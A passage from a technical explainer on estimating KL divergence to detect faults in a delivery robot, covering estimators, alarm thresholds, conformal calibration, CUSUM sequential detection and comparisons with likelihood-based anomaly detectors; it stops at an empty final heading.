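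With 30 bins and 200 deployment observations, the estimate is biased upward by about 0.07 nats, which is close to the threshold of 0.10 nats even when the system is healthy. Under the chi-squared approximation, about 8% of healthy samples exceed the threshold for each variable, even without empty bins. With 10,000 observations the bias would be only 0.0015 nats, so the same threshold would flag healthy behaviour far more often in the deployment with 200 observations.

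### A filter for noisy sensor data

Zhou and colleagues avoid empty reference bins by instead building the reference from the entire data series, including anomalies, so every reading in a local window also appears in the reference. This works if anomalies are rare enough for normal readings to dominate.

The test case is a laser scan of the inside of a metal pipe, with one reading per millimetre of length and degree of circumference. The pipe has ten circular defects 5 to 15 mm across, some cut through the wall and others halfway, and a welding strip, which should not be flagged as damage. The scan contains 67 distinct sensor values, so the reference histogram has 67 bins. Around each point, the filter takes a window of 121 by 3 readings, builds a histogram with 60 bins and computes its divergence from the reference.

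The resulting colour map showed all ten defects with no false positives, and the welding strip was clearly recognisable. Zhou and colleagues describe the filter as needing no preset threshold, but they had to tune the window and the number of bins. With a window of 21 readings in a single row, shallow and deep holes looked alike. A window of 401 by 7 readings marked healthy metal near the holes as damaged and missed some small defects. The perfect result came from one pipe after tuning, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform on a new pipe with unknown defects.

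The researchers also found that when about 10% of the whole series was anomalous, the contaminated reference changed the score by about 5% at a point near a defect. The error grows as anomalies become more common, so a fault lasting through most of an autonomous system's record would become part of what the monitor treats as normal. The method also needs the whole series before it can score the first point. The researchers note that a baseline from other data would allow online use, but empty bins could then return.

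The score isn't strictly a KL divergence when the two histograms have different bin widths. The formula divides the probability in a window bin by the probability in a reference bin. A divergence between densities would first divide each probability by its own bin width. The score therefore differs from that divergence by the logarithm of the ratio of the widths, and it can be negative. Since a window's bin width depends on the range of its readings, part of the difference in score between a hole and smooth metal may come from the range alone.

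### Fitting a Gaussian

If a continuous signal is roughly normal, an engineer can skip the bins and estimate only means and variances. For one variable,

D(p‖q) = ln(σ_q/σ_p) + [σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²] / (2σ_q²) − ½

Suppose the robot's speed has a mean of 1.2 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reference distribution. If the mean rises to 1.4, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the mean stays the same, doubling the standard deviation gives 0.81 nats and halving it gives 0.32, so the score rises more for erratic speeds than for unusually steady ones.

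For d variables with mean vectors μ and covariance matrices Σ, the formula becomes

D(p‖q) = ½ { tr(Σ_q⁻¹Σ_p) + (μ_p − μ_q)ᵀ Σ_q⁻¹ (μ_p − μ_q) − d + ln(det Σ_q / det Σ_p) }

This version does reflect changes in correlation, and it needs far fewer observations than a joint histogram. With three variables it has nine parameters and a nominal bias of about 0.02 nats at n = 200, compared with 1.7 nats for the 1,000 cells above. With ten variables the bias rises to 0.16 nats. If the window has no more observations than variables, the estimated covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the score is infinite.

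The formula uses only means and covariances, so other differences between two distributions don't affect the result. Suppose one robot spends half its time at 0.4 metres per second and half at 1.6, while another's speeds follow a normal distribution with the same mean, 1.0, and the same standard deviation. The formula gives a divergence of zero between them, although only the first robot lurches. Zhou and colleagues cite several fault detectors that rely on a Gaussian approximation, but they use histograms instead, partly because the approximation fits many sensor signals poorly.

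### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on each observation and averages the bumps. To estimate the divergence, the monitor computes one such density from the window and another from the reference, then averages the logarithm of their ratio over the observations in the window. When it evaluates the window's density at an observation, it should exclude that observation from the estimate, because the observation's own bump would inflate the score.

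The engineer must choose the bandwidth h, the width of the bumps. This choice matters most for unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose the robot reaches a speed 1 metre per second above the highest in the reference. With a Gaussian bump and h = 0.1, the distance to the nearest reference observation lowers the log density by 50 nats. With h = 0.2, the same distance lowers it by 12.5 nats. Both bandwidths might describe ordinary speeds equally well, so the score for an unusual speed depends more on h than on the robot's behaviour.

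As the number of variables grows, the observations spread out and the density estimate at any point depends on very few observations. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) reports that estimating the two densities separately is often unstable in moderate or high dimensions, which makes the divergence estimate unstable too.

### Nearest neighbours

The estimator that Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú published in 2009 lets the data set the scale at each point. For each observation i in the window, let ρ_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other window observations, and ν_i the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference. (Here k counts neighbours, not categories.) *Irreversibility and symmetry breaking in the creation and annihilation of defects* (2025), a physics study that uses the method, sets out the derivation. A ball of radius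 ρ_i contains k of the other n − 1 window observations, so the density p near the point is roughly k/(n − 1) divided by the volume of the ball. The same argument with ν_i and the m reference observations gives q. In the ratio, k and the constant in the volume formula cancel, which leaves

D̂ = (d/n) Σ ln(ν_i/ρ_i) + ln[m/(n − 1)]

The last term corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Suppose there are two variables, 200 points in the window and 20,000 in the reference. If the robot is healthy, a point in the window is typically about ten times closer to its nearest neighbour in the reference than to its nearest neighbour in the window. The first term is then about −4.6 nats, and the correction adds back 4.6.

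A k-nearest-neighbour estimate of the divergence does not require choosing bins or a bandwidth. Fernando Pérez-Cruz proved in 2008 that such an estimate converges to the true divergence even with k fixed, although the two density estimates behind it do not converge. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) analysed how fast the bias and variance shrink as the number of samples grows.

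The errors cancel only when both density estimates use neighbours. If q is a known formula instead of a sample, the error in the estimate of p remains, and *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) notes that the simple version is biased even with unlimited data. The estimate is too high by 0.58 nats with one neighbour and by 0.05 nats with ten. A known correction removes this bias, as does choosing the number of neighbours, k, according to the data.

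Repeated values are one of several ways robot data can violate the method's assumptions. A stationary robot reports a speed of exactly zero many times, so ρ_i is zero and the logarithm is infinite. *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) handled the same problem by keeping only unique observations. That would be risky for a robot monitor, because a robot stuck in the road for 100 seconds would contribute a single observation. Adding a little random noise to the readings would keep the repetition visible, but the score would then depend on the amount of noise.

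Time order also causes error, because in a signal sampled ten times a second, an observation's nearest neighbour in the window is often the reading just before or after it. This makes ρ_i too small and the score too high, even for a healthy robot. Excluding neighbours that are close in time reduces the problem. The distances also depend on units, so the engineer has to decide how many metres per second count as much as one metre.

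### Learning the density ratio

The divergence depends on p and q only through their ratio, so a monitor can try to learn the ratio directly, for example by training a classifier to tell window observations from reference observations. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier that assigns probability c(x) to the window gives ln(p/q) = ln[c(x)/(1 − c(x))]. The average of these log-odds over the window observations is the estimated divergence. If the samples differ in size, the engineer subtracts ln(n/m) from each log-odds.

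The classifier needs separate observations for training and scoring, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data and perfectly separate two samples from the same distribution. This would give a healthy robot a very high score. A classifier that is too simple misses real differences between the distributions.

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, turn the same idea into an optimisation problem:

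D(p‖q) = max over g > 0 of { E_p[ln g] − E_q[g] + 1 }

The maximum occurs only at g = p/q. For the robot with the dirty sensor, a function with the correct ratio of 4 for stopping but 1 for going and slowing gives 0.127 nats instead of 0.164. In practice, the estimator replaces both expectations with sample averages and searches a limited family of functions, with a penalty for complicated ones. The mismatched divergence similarly restricts the functions in a variational formula.

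The family of candidate functions must contain the true density ratio, or something close to it, but be small enough to learn from the data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error can shrink at the rate n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, if, among other conditions, the functions are smooth enough and the ratio is bounded above and away from zero. Entirely new behaviour violates the upper bound, so the guarantee does not cover one of the cases a safety monitor most needs to catch.

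Two versions of a learned-ratio method were tested on eight simulated problems with one to three variables. Sample sizes ranged from 100 to 10,000 observations or more, and each setup was repeated 250 times. The version that modelled the logarithm of the ratio generally converged fastest. The version that modelled the ratio itself failed to converge in one three-dimensional problem. A histogram method with bins adapted to the data was sensitive to the number of observations in each bin and became noticeably worse in three dimensions. These results favour learned ratios over joint histograms for robots, whose states can easily have dozens of variables, but they do not show that either method would work at that scale.

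### How large a divergence can the data certify?

The number of reference observations, m, limits how large a divergence any estimator can guarantee. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider lower bounds on D(p‖q) that hold with high probability whatever the distributions are. They prove that such a bound will rarely exceed ln m, even if the monitor knows p exactly. If the bound holds with 99% confidence, it stays below ln m with a probability of at least 96%.

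For example, suppose the delivery robot now does nothing but reverse, and its 10,000 reference decisions contain no reversals. The true divergence is −ln q(reverse). But if a healthy robot reversed once in 10,000 decisions on average, a record of that length would still have a 37% chance of containing no reversals. The record therefore can't rule out that q(reverse) is 1/10,000, which would make the divergence ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The general proof uses the same argument, mixing a fraction 1/m of p into q. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln m nats, and m draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including nothing from the added part. The engineer would need at least 100 million reference decisions to certify 18.4 nats, twice the 9.2 nats in the robot example.

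This limit also applies to neural networks. Belghazi and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a neural estimator called MINE needed only a polynomial number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the proof, which applied a bound for averages of f to an average of exp(f). Very rare observations can dominate an average of exponentials, but a sample will usually contain none of them. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for the more realistic case in which both distributions are known only from samples.

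The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An engineer who assumes a Gaussian reference can compute a divergence of 50 nats from a few hundred observations, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the tails, where there are no data. Justifying an alarm at 0.1 nats is much easier than certifying a large divergence, because it requires only evidence that the divergence isn't close to zero. The limit matters more when ranking incidents by large scores. With a reference of 10,000 decisions, scores of 20 and 50 nats both justify an alarm, but without further assumptions they do not establish that the second incident was further from normal than the first.

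## When should the monitor raise an alarm?

Engineers usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. They then need to know how high a healthy system's scores go, which they can derive from theory, simulate from the reference, or measure on nominal runs.

### The chi-squared threshold

If observations are nominal and independent, 2n·D(p̂‖q) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The alarm threshold for D(p̂‖q) is therefore the chi-squared critical value at the accepted false-alarm rate, divided by 2n. The delivery robot has three actions, which gives two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 9.21 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold is then 0.023 nats for a window of 200 decisions and 0.23 nats for a window of 20.

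A window with 50% goes, 30% slows and 20% stops scores 0.164 nats at any length, but it triggers the alarm at n = 200 but not at n = 20. It contains 40 stops at n = 200, where a healthy robot averages 10, and four at n = 20, where the average is one. By the chi-squared approximation, 3.8% of healthy windows of 20 score at least as high. With these thresholds, the monitor detects the dirty sensor in almost every full window of 200, but in only 41% of windows of 20.

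More categories require a higher threshold. If the engineer records the 21 combinations of action and place, the 1% threshold at n = 200 rises to 0.094 nats. A reference estimated from m decisions is also noisy, so the threshold should be 1 + n/m times as high, which adds only 2% when m is 10,000 and n is 200.

### Simulating the threshold

The approximation treats the counts as continuous, which is hard to justify when a healthy robot stops about once per window. Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Information Divergence is more χ²-distributed than the χ²-statistics*, repeat a common rule of thumb that each category should contain at least five observations. Meeting this rule for the robot's stops takes a window of about 100 decisions.

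A window of 20 has only 231 possible combinations of counts, so we can add up their exact probabilities. The approximate threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gives 0.94%, but the one for 5% gives 3.9%, and the one for 0.1% gives 0.13%. The engineer can't tell from the approximation alone which of these errors to expect.

Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a more familiar measure of the difference between observed and expected counts, does worse here. Its 1% threshold gives false alarms in 2.1% of healthy windows of 20, because every window with four stops exceeds it. Harremoës and Tusnády found that the divergence followed the chi-squared distribution much more closely than Pearson's statistic did when there were two equally likely categories, although the match was worse when the probabilities were very unequal. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard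 Model Physics* (2026) reports the same advantage in a small example from particle physics.

Exact calculation avoids the approximation, but it becomes slow as categories are added. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (Resin, 2020) speeds it up by examining only the counts near their expected values, yet the running time still grows exponentially with the number of categories. Even an exact threshold can't always achieve the intended false-alarm rate, because the score can take only certain values. In Resin's example with three categories and 50 observations, the exact test at the 5% level rejects nominal data 4.81% of the time.

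Setting the threshold by simulation is usually easier. The engineer draws a window of n decisions from the reference, computes its score, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that 1% of the simulated windows exceed. That is about 100 windows, so the actual rate is typically within about 0.1 percentage points of the target. With a 0.1% target, only ten windows exceed the threshold, so the same relative precision requires more simulations.

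The simulation should repeat every step that adds noise to the real score. *Generalised Score Distribution* (2022), which uses this method to check whether a statistical model fits survey-style ratings, refits the model to each simulated sample. Similarly, if a monitor has a short reference record, each simulation should draw a new reference as well as a new window.

### Calibrating on nominal runs

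Simulation from q still assumes that the model behind it is right. Conformal calibration replaces the model with held-out nominal runs, meaning runs that the engineer did not use to build the reference. For the delivery robot, the procedure is:

1. Collect M trouble-free deliveries and record the highest score the monitor reaches during each one.
2. Sort these M scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm probability of at most δ per delivery, set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, rounding up.

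The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. Suppose there are 99 calibration deliveries and δ is 1%. The threshold is then the highest of the 99 scores. If a new healthy delivery is no different from the others, each of the 100 deliveries is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1%. With fewer than 99 calibration deliveries, the required position in the ranking doesn't exist, and no finite threshold can give this guarantee.

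The +1 is easy to leave out, but it matters when M is small. With 20 runs and a target of 10%, the ordinary 90th percentile is the 18th score, which a new run exceeds with probability 3/21, or 14%. Including the +1 moves the threshold to the 19th score and lowers that probability to 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

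The method uses only the ranks of the scores, so it gives false alarms at the chosen rate even if the estimate of the divergence is biased, provided the monitor computes it in the same way during calibration and operation. A useless score, such as a random number drawn for each delivery, would also give false alarms at that rate, so the guarantee does not cover how many faults the monitor catches.

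The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer who collects 99 unusually quiet deliveries gets a threshold that is too low. With M = 99, there is a 14% chance that the threshold's false-alarm rate is above 2%. More calibration runs reduce this risk.

A single threshold may not suit every part of a task. A robot arm's score might rise every time it grasps an object, even when nothing is wrong. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitor robot policies that act on images and instructions, use a threshold that changes during a run. They find the largest gap between each calibration run's score and the average nominal profile, then use a high percentile of those gaps to set the threshold's margin from that profile.

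All of this requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. Successive one-second windows usually aren't exchangeable because they resemble their neighbours. Treating a whole delivery as one observation allows for dependence within the delivery, but deliveries can also change over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the calibrated rate may not hold in deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on familiar tasks before monitoring unfamiliar ones, and notes that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

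Some weaker guarantees hold without exchangeability. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that the method remains valid for many dependent processes if the engineer accepts a larger error probability.

### Alarms per day

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, the delivery robot would raise about four false alarms a day. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system. Stating the rate in operating time makes this burden easier to judge. For example, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes its threshold as giving one false alarm roughly every three hours, or about one in 1,080 readings at one reading every ten seconds.

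When windows are long, reducing false alarms can have little effect on detection. Allowing one false alarm a week from separate windows of 200 corresponds to a rate of 0.033% per window, which raises the robot's threshold from 0.023 to 0.040 nats. The dirty-sensor robot scores about 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.046, so the monitor would still detect the fault in nearly every full window.

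Overlapping windows produce more false alarms. If the monitor updates its window every second, it evaluates 86,400 windows a day, and a healthy robot's score exceeds the 1% threshold in about 864 of them. These windows come in clusters because neighbouring windows share 199 of their 200 decisions, but a rough diffusion approximation still gives around 30 clusters a day, about seven times the number of false alarms from non-overlapping windows. The engineer should therefore simulate or record whole nominal days and calibrate the threshold on the highest score from each, as conformal calibration does with deliveries.

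The chi-squared threshold is even less accurate when actions are correlated. With the 1% threshold, the monitor would raise about 93 false alarms a day for the robot that normally repeats its previous action half the time. The correct threshold is three times as high, at 0.069 nats. To find it by simulation, the engineer has to generate sequences with the same dependence between actions, for example by resampling long stretches of the nominal log instead of individual decisions.

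Zhang and Paschalidis derive their central-limit threshold for the score that compares transitions from a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. Their method also suits windows that cover a fixed time but contain different numbers of observations. The monitor reuses one set of simulated Gaussian vectors and rescales the result for each window size.

### Sequential detection

A monitor that evaluates separate windows can't raise an alarm until the current window ends. Sequential detection updates the evidence after every observation. The standard method when p is known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It starts at W₀ = 0 and computes

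W_t = max{ 0, W_{t−1} + log [ p(x_t) / q(x_t) ] }

The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. Each observation adds the same log-likelihood ratio as in the Neyman–Pearson test, so the sum tends to fall while the robot is healthy. The zero in the formula keeps the sum from becoming negative, which would delay a later alarm.

Setting h = ln γ ensures that the mean number of observations between false alarms is at least γ. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, for large γ, the smallest achievable detection delay is about

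ln γ / D(p‖q)

and that CUSUM achieves it, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, recounts. The delay here is the average in the worst case, when the fault begins after the least helpful possible sequence of earlier observations. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes a stronger result, that with a suitable threshold CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ.

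For the robot, a 1% false-alarm rate per separate window of 200 decisions corresponds to one false alarm every 20,000 decisions. With γ = 20,000, ln γ is 9.9 nats. The dirty sensor adds 0.164 nats per decision, so the delay is about 60 decisions, or one minute. The monitor with separate windows would take about 160 decisions on average, because the fault usually starts partway through a window. For the robot that has lost the ability to stop, D(p‖q) is only 0.052 nats, and even a CUSUM tuned to that fault takes about 190 decisions.

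*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to signals from a language model as it starts to produce false statements. It estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word) and calculates a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. This minimum depends on a Gaussian model of a 33-dimensional signal. The formula is also least reliable for small γ and very short delays, where the terms it leaves out matter most.

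CUSUM also assumes independent observations. If engineers tune it to detect the dirty sensor, eight consecutive stops add 11.1 nats, which is enough to trigger the robot's alarm from zero. A healthy robot waiting at a red light would therefore trigger a false alarm in eight seconds. Replacing p(x) and q(x) with transition probabilities helps, because a stop is much less surprising when it follows another stop.

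### When the fault is unknown

The delay of 60 decisions is achievable only if p is known. A CUSUM tuned to the wrong fault can miss the real one entirely. For example, if the robot loses its ability to stop, the sum tuned to the dirty sensor falls by 0.207 nats per decision, compared with 0.121 for a healthy robot. This more dangerous fault therefore makes an alarm less likely than it is when the robot is healthy.

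If engineers know something about the possible faults, they can design for the one hardest to distinguish from nominal behaviour. Suppose they care about any fault that makes the robot stop in at least 20% of its decisions. The distribution in this group closest to q has a divergence of 0.140 nats from it. A CUSUM tuned to that distribution accumulates evidence at least that fast for every fault in the group, so the delay is at most about 71 decisions. For the dirty sensor, not knowing p therefore adds about ten decisions to the delay. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops this approach and derives an upper limit on the factor by which the delay can grow. The limit applies only to the faults the engineers included, so this detector would still miss a robot that can't stop.

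A more general detector estimates p as observations arrive. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) mentions two standard options, choosing the alternative that best fits the recent data or averaging over many alternatives. The monitor also has to consider different possible start times for the fault, because observations from before the fault would contaminate the estimate of p. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) addresses this by estimating p from only recent observations.

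*Sequential anomaly identification with sampling constraints for composite hypotheses* (Tsopelakos, Fellouris and Milenkovic, 2026) analyses a related problem in which normal and anomalous behaviour each have a set of possible distributions, and the monitor must decide which set a data source's distribution belongs to. When the monitor can observe every source continuously, the time needed to identify an anomalous source grows like |ln α| divided by the divergence of that source's distribution from the nearest normal one, where α is the accepted probability of any false alarm.

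This means that a broad definition of normal slows detection. Suppose the robot goes in 60% of its decisions on rainy days, slows in 30% and stops in 10%, and the engineer counts this as normal too. The dirty-sensor distribution is only 0.047 nats from the rainy-day reference, so evidence accumulates at less than a third of its former rate, even on a dry day.

One method scores each observation using an estimate of the distribution made only from earlier observations. It then compares the total score with that of the normal distribution that best fits the observations. Because each estimate is made before the observation it scores, the estimated likelihood divided by the true one averages 1 at every step. This limits the chance that the evidence for an anomaly ever reaches a given level when the source is normal, even if the monitor checks after every observation and the estimates are poor.

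Poor estimates delay the alarm. After t observations from k categories, an estimate falls short of p by about (k − 1)/(2t) nats on average. Over n observations, the total shortfall is roughly ½(k − 1) ln n nats. For the dirty sensor, with three categories, this raises the delay from about 60 decisions to 90. If the engineer distinguishes 21 combinations of action and place, the delay exceeds 400 decisions. These calculations assume that the fault is present from the first observation. Tsopelakos and colleagues assume the same for every anomalous source, so their results do not cover a robot that develops a fault during a delivery.

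Assuming a convenient shape for p can also delay the monitor's decision. When the monitor can sample only some sources at a time, it should take more observations from those that are harder to classify. Tsopelakos and colleagues construct an example with two anomalous sources, in which a Gaussian approximation has the correct mean and variance but makes one source look far harder to classify than it is. The monitor then takes almost all its observations from that source, and the total decision time can be arbitrarily many times longer than necessary. Their experiments are all simulations with independent observations, so they support the theory but don't test it on the correlated data a real robot produces.

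### Several channels

A robot may have separate monitors for its actions, speed, steering and battery. If ten independent channels each have a 1% false-alarm rate per window, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 9.6%. To keep the combined rate at or below 1%, the standard correction divides 1% by the number of channels, so each channel gets 0.1%. The correction remains valid when the channels are correlated, although it then gives fewer false alarms than intended.

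The correction raises the threshold slowly as channels are added. For ten channels with three categories each, it raises the threshold at n = 200 from 0.023 to 0.035 nats. Tsopelakos and colleagues similarly add ln M to the threshold for M sources, which is 2.3 nats for ten. In the CUSUM example, the extra 2.3 nats add about 14 decisions to the delay in detecting the dirty sensor.

Alternatively, engineers can calibrate the channels together. They convert each channel's score to a common scale, such as its rank among nominal scores, then record the highest value across all channels in each nominal run and use these maxima to set one threshold. This automatically accounts for correlation between channels. It still works best for faults that strongly affect one channel, because a small change spread over all ten may leave every score below the threshold.

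## How does KL divergence compare with likelihood-based and density-based detectors?

A monitor can also score behaviour without estimating the observed distribution. An engineer fits a model to the nominal record, and the monitor scores each new observation by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability or density the model assigns it. This likelihood-based detector is easier to build than a KL monitor and needs no window of observations. The two methods give the same result on many faults, and a short identity shows where they differ.

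### Surprisal is divergence plus entropy

For any observation x, −log q(x) equals −log p(x) plus log[p(x)/q(x)]. Averaging both sides over draws from p gives

E_p[−log q] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The left-hand side is the average surprisal, or cross-entropy. It is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the current behaviour.

With a single discrete observation, p̂ puts all its probability on one action, so its entropy is zero and the KL score equals the surprisal. One stop by the delivery robot scores 3.00 nats on either, and one go scores 0.36. The two scores can differ only when the monitor scores a window containing more than one kind of action. For a single continuous reading, the monitor can compute the surprisal but not the KL score, because one point is not enough to estimate a density.

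The table applies the identity to the robot, with all values in nats:

| Behaviour | Go / slow / stop | Average surprisal | Entropy | D(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 70 / 25 / 5% | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0 |
| Dirty sensor | 50 / 30 / 20% | 1.193 | 1.030 | 0.164 |
| Cannot stop | 75 / 25 / 0% | 0.614 | 0.562 | 0.052 |
| Only goes | 100 / 0 / 0% | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Slows instead of stopping | 62.2 / 37.8 / 0% | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.083 |

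An alarm on high average surprisal would catch the dirty sensor but miss the other three faults. The robot that does nothing but go has the lowest surprisal of all. For all four faults, the KL score exceeds 0.023 nats, the 1% threshold for a window of 200.

The KL score is still not the better safety monitor in general, because it also raises an alarm for a healthy robot that does nothing but go on a long, empty path. Average surprisal avoids this false alarm but misses the failed brake, because it ignores behaviour that has become more predictable.

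### A Gaussian example

The disagreement grows with the number of variables. Suppose a monitor reads 100 independent signals, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference q. A faulty smoothing filter then halves every standard deviation but leaves the means unchanged.

The surprisal of a reading under q is 50 ln(2π) plus half its squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 100 for nominal readings and 25 for faulty ones, so average surprisal falls by 37.5 nats, from 141.9 to 104.4, and the faulty readings look more normal than the nominal ones. The entropy of the faulty readings is also lower, by 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats. D(p‖q) is the drop in entropy minus the drop in surprisal, which is 31.8 nats.

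Density under q is highest at the centre, but in 100 dimensions nominal readings almost never fall near it. They lie about 10 units from the centre, while faulty readings lie about 5 units away, where the density is high but the healthy system almost never produces readings.

### Likelihood failures in image models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this problem with images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained generative models, which learn a density over images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested the models on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The usual measure is surprisal in bits per dimension, where each dimension is one colour value of one pixel. One model, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10 but averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and only 2.389 on the house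 numbers. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the house numbers averaged about 3,300 bits less surprisal.

The same happened with two other kinds of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not help. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single constant colour got the lowest surprisal of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

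To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log-density around a mean shared by two datasets. The difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately half the trace of its curvature times the difference in covariance. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is −1 and the variance changes by −0.75 in each of 100 dimensions, so the difference is exactly 37.5 nats. House-number images have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and smaller variances, so they "sit inside" it. Turning images greyer, which shrinks their variance, also raised their likelihood.

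*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains the failure more generally, using the identity above. If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy than the training data, their average surprisal can be lower even when the model is perfect. Surprisal can also rank most individual pairs of unfamiliar and familiar inputs wrongly. If the unfamiliar input's log-likelihood is higher by μ on average, and the difference has variance σ² across random pairs, then by Chebyshev's inequality at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs are ranked wrongly. In the Gaussian example, μ is 37.5 and σ² is 53.1, so surprisal ranks at least 96% of pairs wrongly and its AUROC is at most 4%.

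It is less certain how much of the image failure comes from entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments to separate the two terms, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also point out that if photographs and house numbers don't overlap, a perfect model of one should give the other an infinite divergence. The actual models didn't, so poor fit probably explains part of the failure.

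A KL score would not include the entropy term, but for images this advantage is largely theoretical. Estimating the score for a window of images requires estimating both p and q in thousands of dimensions, where the estimators described earlier perform badly.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

To address the failure, Nalisnick and others proposed a typicality test in 2019 that flags data whose average surprisal is far above or far below the entropy of the reference. The test easily detects the faulty filter, because the fault lowers surprisal by 37.5 nats and nominal surprisal has a standard deviation of only 7.1 nats.

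Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that a typicality test controls for the entropy of the reference but not for that of the incoming data, so a change in the data's entropy can cancel the divergence. This happens with the robot that slows instead of stopping, whose average surprisal exactly equals the nominal value. Even for the robot that goes in 75% of its decisions and cannot stop, a typicality test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the fault in only about 60% of 200-decision windows. The KL score detects it in every window, because any window without a stop scores at least 0.051 nats.

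A likelihood-ratio detector uses a second model, r, as a background. It flags an observation x when log[q(x)/r(x)] is low. The average of this quantity over p is

D(p‖r) − D(p‖q)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that ratio methods have worked well on images because the entropy term cancels in the ratio. Some of these methods use a background model trained on randomly perturbed training images or on millions of unrelated ones, and others replace that model with an ordinary compression format such as PNG. Unlike a typicality test on a batch or a KL window score, these methods can score one image at a time.

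The background still has to suit the fault. If the engineer chooses a broad background for the 100 signals, a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, nominal data have an average log-ratio of 31.8 nats. For the faulty filter, the average is D(p‖r) − D(p‖q), which is 91.8 − 31.8, or 60.0 nats. The faulty data again look more normal, because the background fits them even worse than the reference does. If r were p itself, the first term would be zero and the score would be −D(p‖q). A KL monitor approximates this by fitting r to the current window, as in the generalised likelihood-ratio test.

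### Densities depend on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density can be an unreliable anomaly score even if the model of q is exact. Density is probability per unit volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to record events, and the choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary. Changing coordinates can stretch some regions and compress others, which changes the density of events without making them any more or less normal.

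Suppose the delivery robot's speed is uniform between 0 and 2 metres per second. Its density is 0.5 everywhere, so every speed gets the same surprisal. If the engineer instead records braking distance, which at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared is half the squared speed, the density becomes 0.5 divided by the speed. That is 5 per metre at a speed of 0.1 and 0.25 per metre at a speed of 2. The higher speed now gets 3.0 nats more surprisal than the lower one, only because the engineer recorded a different variable. Converting metres to feet would add the same constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged, so the problem comes from nonlinear changes of variable.

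Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, every distribution has an invertible change of coordinates that makes it uniform. Every point then has the same density, so a typicality test accepts every point. Other changes of coordinates can rank chosen points by density in almost any order. They conclude that density-based methods rely on unstated assumptions about which coordinates are meaningful, and ask designers to make those assumptions explicit.

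The KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor at each point and leaves the ratio p/q unchanged. Its estimators do have it, because the nearest-neighbour distances and bin widths discussed earlier depend on scale. In practice, the objection is also weaker for a robot than for an abstract density, because engineers often have good physical reasons to prefer one coordinate over another.

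### The debate in 2025 and 2026

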